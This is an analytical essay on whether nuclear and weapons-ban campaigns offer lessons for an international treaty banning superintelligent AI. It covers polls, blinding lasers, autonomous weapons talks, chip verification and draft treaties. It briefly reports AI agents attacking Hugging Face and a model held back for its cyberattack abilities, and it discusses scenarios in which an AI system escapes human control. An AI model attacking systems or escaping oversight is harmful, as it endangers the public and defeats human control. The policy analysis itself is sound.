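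Whether a victim's story helps to prevent catastrophe depends largely on the remedy campaigners attach to it. Age checks would protect teenagers from chatbots but do nothing about a dangerous virus. Requiring outside testing before release, and the withdrawal of any model that proves dangerous, could help with both. Making companies liable for harm would fall somewhere in between, since it would give them a reason to be careful, but no company could compensate for the deaths of millions. The Red Lines organisers include child safety in their list of examples, so a government could agree to ban AI-generated images of child abuse, which are already illegal in many countries, and claim to have met their demand.

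### What polls and experiments show

Most people in Britain and the United States tell pollsters they want caution. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that 72% of the British public would feel more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it, up from 62% in 2023, according to Transformer. In an autumn 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64% said developers should never build superhuman AI or should wait until it is proven safe. But the British question was about feeling comfortable, and people can want regulation without wanting a ban.

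Voters seem less persuaded than politicians by the argument that America must race China on AI. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulation, asked voters to choose between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. But the question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose.

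In a 2025 Gallup survey, about four in five Americans wanted AI safety rules even if they slowed development, and about as many thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people must therefore hold both views. People in the 24-country nuclear survey similarly supported a ban while wanting an ally to protect them.

People may not think of extinction when they think about AI. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI. AI has improved a lot since then, so the answers could well be different now.

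Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate effects or benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. So campaigners can probably talk about extinction without drawing attention away from people AI has already hurt. The experiments didn't test whether a bereaved parent's story would make anyone more worried about extinction.

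Researchers could find out by adapting the experiment in which Herzog and colleagues tested arguments against the TPNW. They could tell some people that China might cheat on an AI treaty, have others hear either a parent's testimony or a nurse's account of a pandemic ward, and then ask all of them about the treaty. If the nurse's account raised support for the treaty but the parent's testimony raised support only for child-protection laws, campaigners would have a good reason to invite more nurses to speak.

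## Bans sought before there were victims

Campaigners on catastrophic AI risk want governments to prevent a harm that nobody has suffered yet, so they have no equivalent of the hibakusha. Governments have faced similar requests about weapons. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. Since 2013 campaigners have sought a ban on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike, but have not got one so far.

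Both proposals went to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which governments can add protocols on particular weapons. It now has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a protocol.

### How the Red Cross made the case against blinding lasers

The lens of the eye focuses a laser beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, so a beam too weak to burn skin can destroy the cells a person sees with, which do not grow back. Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, but it made little progress for many years.

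The ICRC revived it by studying the injury that laser weapons would cause, holding four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The first, in June 1989, brought together specialists in laser weapons, eye doctors, psychologists who studied blindness, and lawyers. A smaller group met the following year to examine what lasers do to the eye.

These experts had almost no victims of laser weapons to study, but the injury was already familiar. Doctors had treated retinas burned in laboratory accidents, and psychologists knew how adults cope when they suddenly lose their sight. Many become severely depressed, and they have to relearn how to dress, cook and cross a road. Anyone could get some idea of sudden blindness by closing their eyes and trying to find the door.

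Defenders of blinding lasers argued that a blinded soldier is better off than a dead one. But an army would carry lasers as well as rifles, so it would still shoot people as well as blind them. Conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the soldiers they hit, and many of the rest recover, while a blinding laser would disable most of its victims for life.

The United States at first opposed a ban on blinding lasers. Its military lawyers had concluded that blinding soldiers on purpose was lawful, according to Human Rights Watch, an American group that investigated the laser programmes. The army had sent two laser systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them. The United States changed its policy in September 1995, a few weeks before the CCW's first review conference. The parties adopted the ban in Vienna on 13 October (Doswald-Beck, 1996, *New Protocol on Blinding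 Laser Weapons*). It took effect in July 1998.

### What armies gave up

The protocol is narrow. In the ICRC's summary, it prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with glasses. It does not cover blinding that happens as a side effect of lawful use, and it bans transfers but not production. Armies kept the lasers that measure distances, guide bombs, damage sensors or dazzle people temporarily. They also had a substitute for the banned weapons, since a soldier close enough to aim a laser at someone's eyes could usually shoot instead.

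Powerful armies also stood to gain from a ban on blinding lasers. The weapons could be as small as a rifle and were close to large-scale production, according to an ICRC statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute. A Chinese company was already advertising one that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. American pilots and gunners depend on their sight, so the spread of cheap blinding lasers would have threatened them too. *Humanitarian security regimes* (Garcia, 2015) quotes an American statement that the country did not intend "to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using".

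A blinding laser had probably injured at least one person before the ban. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) describes an American soldier in the Kuwaiti desert in 1991 who saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and instantly lost his sight. The ICRC called him one of the first known victims. The protocol might not have protected him, because he was looking through a rangefinder and the protocol covers only weapons designed to blind "unenhanced vision".

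### A campaign about who decides

Some of the people and groups behind the nuclear ban also warned about autonomous weapons. Jakob Kellenberger, whose 2010 speech helped start the humanitarian initiative, spoke about them in September 2011. In April 2012, Article 36 became the first non-governmental organisation to propose an outright ban, according to the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. A year later, Human Rights Watch and its partners launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

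The campaign used the laser protocol as a model. In a memo, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) argued that blinding lasers and fully autonomous weapons would both cause suffering and offend the public conscience, and that governments could stop both before they spread. Human Rights Watch made the comparison at length in *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), when it could still say that fully autonomous weapons "do not exist yet". In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof accepts that new regulation is needed but says the comparison ignores crucial distinctions.

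One such distinction concerns the injury, since a bullet makes the same wound whether a soldier or a program chose the target. Campaigners therefore object mainly to how the decision is made. They argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates that person's dignity, because a machine has no compassion and cannot understand what it is doing. They also argue that nobody would be held responsible for a wrongful death, since the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer could each blame another. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch warned of obstacles to justice for "potential victims" (Common Dreams, 2015).

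Both arguments are serious, but doctors have no special authority on either. The campaign also lacks the short causal chain that Keck and Sikkink thought would help, because it argues that responsibility would be hard to trace.

Governments that want autonomous weapons can claim a humanitarian advantage for them. At talks in July 2022, Russia, India and the United States argued that such weapons could reduce civilian casualties, and Russia added that the weapons cannot panic. Cuba replied that the human tendency to panic may be a good thing. Nuclear-armed states have never been able to claim that their weapons would injure fewer people than the alternatives, so the Oslo conference did not have to answer this argument.

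### Deadlock in Geneva

The CCW's parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. At their 2021 review conference most of them wanted a binding treaty, but Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed one, so the parties agreed only to keep considering proposals. At a five-day meeting the following March, Russia held up approval of the agenda for two days because sanctions had kept its delegates from travelling. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) concluded from this record that supporters of a treaty should negotiate it outside the CCW.

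The group took the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear bans as models and recommended four features they shared: a common aim, majority voting, a deadline, and a place in the talks for survivors and campaigners. Like the TPNW's supporters, it was counting partly on stigma, in this case against removing human control.

Supporters of a treaty have followed only part of this advice. In November 2023 they took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where 164 states backed a first resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* describes consultations in New York in May 2025 that were open to every state and also covered ethics and human rights. But detailed work on a text stayed in Geneva, under the consensus rule.

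A group of experts from the CCW's parties finished that text overnight on 4–5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text describes the weapons, states that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts. The final version leaves out design and development, refers only to the laws of war and not to human rights law, and no longer mentions ethical considerations, which were the campaign's main argument.

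On 29 October the General Assembly voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, while China and Iran abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Support had barely changed since the first resolution in 2023, which mainly asked for a report, whereas in the nuclear case support fell as the commitment grew. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution but opposed this one. Earlier in October it had proposed spending five years on a non-binding text.

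The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations. Diplomats accused Russia of stalling but said the Americans had looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on *The Guardian*'s coverage. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement.

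Shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, the parties agreed to two more years of work. The experts are to develop an "instrument" by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The conference failed by the standard of the UN secretary-general, who had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026.

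Supporters might be able to escape the deadlock without leaving the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties, 65 or more, can call a conference to negotiate a protocol. By September, 70 parties had said they were ready to negotiate, so there appear to be enough votes. However, Article 8 also requires new protocols to be adopted in the same way as the original convention, which governments agreed by consensus, so opponents could try to use their veto again at the conference. Many supporters may also prefer a weaker text that the United States accepts to a stronger one that it ignores.

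### What the fighting has shown

A UN panel reported in March 2021 that the first autonomous drone attack might have taken place in Libya, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*. The panel did not name anyone the drone had killed.

There is stronger evidence from Ukraine that the weapons exist. Both sides jam each other's radio signals, so some drones can finish an attack on their own after losing contact with the pilot. Stop Killer Robots says autonomous weapons are now in use there. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to choose their own targets had appeared in some conflicts but were not yet widespread (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

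It is hard to prove that a machine chose a particular victim. A pilot may have picked out a soldier and let the drone fly the last few hundred metres, or the drone may have found him by itself, and the body would look the same either way. Public information often does not settle how far a person was involved (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026), and the army that launched the drone keeps any records. Campaigners against cluster munitions, by contrast, could count unexploded bomblets in a field without help from the army that used them. In September, negotiators also cut traceability from the experts' text, though it might have helped investigators to reconstruct how a target was chosen.

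Thousands of families in Gaza and Iran can name relatives killed by air strikes, and reporters have linked many strikes to AI. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that a program called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name. The Israeli army disputed this account. Even if the report is accurate, a person approved each strike, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used in Geneva. The campaign Stop Killer Robots lists Gaza and Iran under "military AI more broadly".

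A treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore do nothing about the AI-related deaths that reporters have documented best. The General Assembly handles military AI in a separate resolution, which passed 167 to five in 2025 and led only to informal discussions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

The fighting has made it harder to dismiss the campaign as science fiction, but no survivor has been able to show that a machine selected them for attack. It has also given more armies a reason to keep the weapons. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) no longer describes the threat as distant. The ICRC wants to ban only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to limit when, where and against which targets armies may use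 the rest.

### How the two cases compare

| Feature | Blinding lasers in 1995 | Autonomous weapons in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Picturing the injury | Easy, because people already know what blindness is | Hard, because the wound is ordinary and the objection is to how the target was chosen |
| Defining the object | Fairly clear: a laser designed to blind permanently | Disputed, since ships have had guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically for decades |
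| Military value | Low, since armies kept their other lasers and had other ways to stop a soldier | High, especially where jamming cuts off pilots |
| A forum without a veto | The General Assembly was available, but supporters did not need it | The General Assembly is available, but supporters have used it only for resolutions and consultations |

The laser protocol shows that governments can ban a weapon before it has harmed many people. Which feature made the ban possible is unclear, because lasers had the advantage on the first three features in the table. The table also does not show that a vote would produce a treaty on autonomous weapons, since supporters have not tried holding a vote.

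At the 1995 Vienna conference, the governments negotiating the laser protocol were also supposed to tighten the rules on landmines, but SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, records that they completed only the laser protocol. Landmines had many victims and caused injuries that anyone could picture, but armies all over the world relied on them. This suggests that under a consensus rule, low military value helps a ban more than a large number of victims does. But this is only one more case, and the landmine rules were more complicated to negotiate.

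The military value of laser weapons is also hard to judge in hindsight, because they may look less useful simply because governments gave them up. Human Rights Watch was still finding new American laser programmes in 1995, so part of the Pentagon presumably thought the weapons were worth having.

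## How far the nuclear comparison carries over to AI

People who want to reframe catastrophic AI risk have few of the advantages that the people who reframed nuclear weapons after 2010 started with. The United States had bombed two cities, and survivors could describe what happened. Scientists agreed on what one bomb does to a city. A warhead is a distinct object with no civilian use, and only governments own them. Campaigners also had decades to do their work.

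### Survivors and science

Advanced AI has not yet caused a mass disaster, so the parents and investigators who have spoken publicly about its harms describe smaller events. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several cite the lack of an AI disaster as a major difference, on the grounds that Hiroshima united governments in a way that nothing has yet done for AI.

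The bombing of Hiroshima did not by itself produce agreement about nuclear weapons. Most Americans approved of the atomic bombings, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to control the bomb. The NPT's members did not jointly express concern about the humanitarian consequences until 2010, 65 years after the bombings. Hiroshima's survivors did serve as witnesses in the later campaign.

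The difference in scientific knowledge is more important. Researchers know what a nuclear explosion does to a city, though they cannot say how likely one is. They disagree about both the effects and the likelihood of losing control of an AI system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The rest presumably thought it less likely, and all of them were giving opinions rather than measurements. An engineered pandemic is closer to the nuclear case, since doctors know what pandemics do.

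### "No hard scientific evidence"

Afina and Lewis argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Chatham House, June 2023) that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk from AI, whereas nuclear weapons had posed a known and quantifiable existential risk from early on. They also worried that fear of extinction was distracting people from the harm AI already does to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

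They overstate what scientists know about nuclear war when they write that fewer than 100 weapons could destroy the conditions for human habitation. Even the disputed *Nature Food* estimate for a war with 100 weapons falls far short of that. The Oslo conference argued from the harm a single bomb would do, and AI campaigners could also argue from a disaster smaller than extinction.

The evidence about AI has changed since 2023. Miotti recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release because the model could carry out cyberattacks. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Both events show dangerous abilities, but neither shows that a more capable system would escape permanently, or that people could not recover if it did. The Chatham House objection therefore still holds for extinction, but it is weaker for catastrophes such as an attack on a country's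 power and water.

It may also be impossible to get hard evidence of a permanent loss of control in time, because the clearest proof would be the event itself. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should not wait for another warning shot. The case for banning blinding lasers in advance was easier to make because doctors were already familiar with the injury.

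### What inspectors could count

One bomb dropped by one aircraft burned the people of Hiroshima, but AI would seldom cause harm so directly. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) expect AI's most important effects to come through the systems it changes. They think the danger depends less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can reach and which decisions people let it shape. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to plan how to make a virus, orders DNA from one company and pays another to run the experiments in an automated laboratory. Each company could blame the others. If people lost control of an AI system, the system itself would be the cause of the harm, but campaigners might not get the chance to use that as evidence.

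Governments would also have to define what they were banning. Bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of both. AI is software, which people can copy and publish. Superintelligence is especially hard to define in a treaty because the definition depends on abilities that nobody can test until the system exists.

Most proposals get around this by counting chips, since developers need thousands of specialised ones to train a leading model. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that, with preparation, the main problems of checking how countries use AI chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. Nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States even shared the locations of its nuclear weapon bases. The preparations would include ways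 to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets.

Other researchers cited in Hatz's review see limits to the comparison between chips and uranium. Chips give off no radiation, so a hidden store is harder to find. A thief can also copy a trained model, which has no nuclear equivalent. Inspectors could therefore count the chips needed to make new systems more easily than they could count existing systems.

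### Useful products with private owners

Nuclear technology has civilian uses, but warheads have none, and most power stations run on uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb. The NPT could therefore let countries have nuclear power while forbidding them the weapons. The same AI model, however, can help a hospital fix its software or help a criminal break into it. Shaw and colleagues cite research showing that governments find restraint harder when a technology is used throughout the economy and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

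Campaigners answer that they want to stop only future systems, so people could keep the ones they have. This would protect most of today's benefits. But the next generation of systems might also find new medicines, and a ban would mean giving those up because of a risk that experts dispute.

Private ownership of AI makes a ban harder in some ways and easier in others. Companies can build new systems faster than governments can write rules, and they lobby against rules they dislike. But a government can stop a company more easily than it can bring itself to scrap its own weapons. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the American government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Anthropic had to disable both models. The government later lifted the restriction, which was meant to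 keep the technology from foreigners rather than to slow its development. Still, the episode showed that Washington can make a leading developer change course quickly.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz finds that researchers can learn from the nuclear past without assuming that AI is much like a bomb. Some borrow concepts, such as "mutual assured AI malfunction", which adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. In this scenario, each power would avoid trying to dominate through superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its data centres.

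Others look for mistakes to avoid, such as those of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. It argues that the NPT became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The plan also gives researchers a precedent for discussing bold ideas, such as an international monopoly on the most powerful chips, because governments once seriously discussed giving up control of atomic energy.

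Most of the precedents in the review are treaties and institutions that nuclear-armed states helped design. Hatz does not discuss the humanitarian initiative, which produced a treaty without those states.

### Why one missing developer matters more

A partial ban on superintelligence would achieve less than a partial ban on nuclear weapons. Supporters of the TPNW can claim some benefits even while the arsenals remain. Members can help victims of nuclear tests and prosecute companies that assist a weapons programme. If even one nuclear-armed state disarmed, there would be fewer weapons to fire.

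Suppose five developers each have a 50% chance of building superintelligence within ten years, and one's success does not affect another's. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%.

If a treaty stops four of the developers, the chance of disaster is still 50%. The disaster would also be just as large, because a single system could cause it. These numbers are invented, but the leading developers are close together. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without making others stop, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

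A partial ban could still be worthwhile if it bought time for safety research, or if the remaining developer became more careful because it had fewer rivals. But a treaty that bound only its members, as the TPNW does, would achieve neither if the leading AI states stayed out. A pledge from a country such as Costa Rica would not slow development, because Costa Rica was not going to build superintelligence anyway. The United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations.

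### The chip lever

Some states without leading AI companies can put pressure on those that have them. Miotti points out that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. The TPNW's members never had similar leverage. One of them, Kazakhstan, mines about two-fifths of the world's uranium, but the largest nuclear powers already have far more bomb material than they need.

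*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* explains why middle powers might want to use this leverage. They are unlikely to win a race to superintelligence, and none of them alone can make a superpower stop. They could ally with one superpower, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". This would work only if their ally won the race, kept control of the system, avoided a major war and then chose to respect their independence. The same group has since drafted an agreement under which middle powers would act together. This agreement differs in most respects from the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit.

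| | Middle-power agreement | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | States with at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its people | The United States and China |
| Main measures at the start | Members stop selling AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services | Members limit the size of training runs, track chips and ban some research |
| Response to a state that carries on | Sanctions, then an embargo, then complete economic isolation | Export controls and sanctions |
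| Last resort | Force, which members would treat as self-defence | Narrow cyber or military operations against the facility |

The middle-power plan would start with fewer governments than the TPNW needed, but with far more economic weight. The TPNW required 50 ratifications, which all counted equally, whether from Kiribati or Mexico. The members of the European Union and India could together just meet both 20% conditions. That coalition would include the Netherlands, where ASML is based, but not Taiwan.

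As the coalition grew, a superpower would lose more by staying outside. The drafters hope that each superpower would eventually prefer joining to being isolated along with its rival. All members would impose the same penalties at the same time, so that Washington or Beijing could not easily single out one member for retaliation.

### Would the middle powers use it?

So far, governments with a place in the chip supply chain have shown little interest in using that position to stop AI. In November 2026 the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, India and five other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the declaration calls for joint action against economic coercion and supply disruptions. The middle-power plan would require its members to cause such disruptions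 themselves.

Most advice to these countries is about how to get more AI. Winter-Levy recommends finding chokepoints in the supply chain to secure access to the best models. Forethought, a research group, suggests that middle powers could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States if Washington refused them access. ECFR wants them to pool their money and catch up. A government that has just seen Washington cut off Mythos may well care more about access than about a ban. The columnist Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

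Many of these countries also rely on the United States for their defence. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are umbrella states, and none of them has joined the TPNW. Taiwan depends on American weapons. If these governments would not risk their alliance over a treaty that places no obligations on the American government, they are unlikely to risk it by cutting off American companies' supply of chips.

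This leverage would also weaken with use. Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), at Cambridge, gives the example of Japan's restrictions on chipmaking chemicals in 2019, which led South Korea to develop its own suppliers. The superpowers could do the same, although advanced chips are much harder to make. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own. A delay of several years would be valuable, but a superpower that expected superintelligence within two or three years might accept almost any economic loss to build it first. The coalition's only remaining option would then be to use force against countries with nuclear weapons.

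Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose something milder than an embargo. According to PYMNTS's summary, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), India, Japan, Brazil, the EU's members and others would let AI companies into their combined markets only after safety tests and independent audits. This is easier to imagine than an embargo because companies want those customers. But a company could still train a dangerous system without selling it in those countries.

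### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

MIRI's draft would include the two most important countries from the start. Members would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take years to complete a prohibited run.

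The draft also bans some AI research, because better methods let developers achieve the same result with less computing. Scher and colleagues report that the amount needed has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only 10²² after n years, where

3ⁿ = 100, so n ≈ 4.2.

In a little over four years, developers could stay below even the lower threshold and still build a system as capable as those the treaty was meant to stop. The research ban is meant to prevent this. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. MIRI admits that governments could abuse these powers, but argues that a race could leave superintelligence under the control of ten people or fewer.

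The upper threshold is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted number of operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another that large. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving safety problems. The chips would still exist, so a state that left the agreement could resume work quickly.

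*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman (2024), gives a reason the two powers might still want to stop. A government that races because it expects superintelligence to bring decisive military power should also expect a frightened rival to consider attacking first. The race would also raise the risk of losing control of the system. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. Reliable inspections could therefore make a deal possible. Inspections would not help if a government thought it could win safely, because it would then want to race whatever its rival did.

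Recent diplomacy suggests that neither government is close to such a deal. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. They did not put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent said that the understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy and that Washington was tightening limits on China's access to chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

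Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, argues that arms control has worked only between equals, while the United States wants a two-year lead before it talks to China. The first claim is too sweeping, because in the naval treaty of 1922 Japan accepted three tonnes of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. But Japan came to resent the ratio and left the treaty in 1936. China might likewise see an agreement that froze an American lead as another Baruch Plan.

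Resentment of a few states with special rights helped to produce the TPNW. Other countries could have the same objection to the executive council proposed in MIRI's draft, which would at first have only two members. But the draft allows the council to expand, and the two governments may need to be able to change the rules quickly.

Some researchers would settle for a slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies would develop superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Governments might accept this more readily than a ban, but inspectors would still have to monitor companies, which would still be building superintelligence.

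### The nuclear timetable

Diplomats took just over seven years to get from the humanitarian clause of May 2010 to the treaty text of July 2017, and the treaty entered into force three and a half years later. The closest AI equivalent of the clause is probably the declaration that 28 countries, including the United States and China, made at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

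| Starting point | Treaty text at the nuclear pace | Entry into force at the nuclear pace |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | December 2030 | July 2034 |
| A new start in December 2026 | January 2034 | August 2037 |

Each nuclear conference after 2010 brought governments closer to a ban, but the AI summits since Bletchley have moved away from safety. Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race* notes that organisers dropped the word "safety" from the summits' title after the first one. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, ended in a non-binding declaration. Negotiators also removed all mention of AI from the draft document of the 2026 NPT conference, according to Shaw and colleagues.

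If the fast forecasts are right, there would be too little time for a treaty. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. They think such systems could produce superintelligence within months or a few years. On either timetable in the table, automated research would probably begin before the treaty entered into force.

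A slower forecast leaves a treaty more time to work. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 2050 as its median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. To meet the institute's demanding standard, AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. On that timeline, a treaty in force by 2037 would have 13 years to change the policies of the leading AI states. The TPNW has been in force for almost six years, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

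Even with a slow forecast, delay would make inspections harder. If the computing needed to train a given system kept falling by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take about 2,400 times fewer by the time diplomats had agreed on a treaty text, and over 100,000 times fewer by the time the treaty entered into force. The trend may not last that long, but if it did, inspectors could no longer tell who was training a dangerous system by counting large groups of chips.

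Governments can move much faster than they did on the TPNW. The cluster munitions talks took 15 months, though the weapon's main users did not take part. After a shock, even rivals may consider ideas they would normally dismiss. The United States presented the Baruch Plan in June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb three years later.
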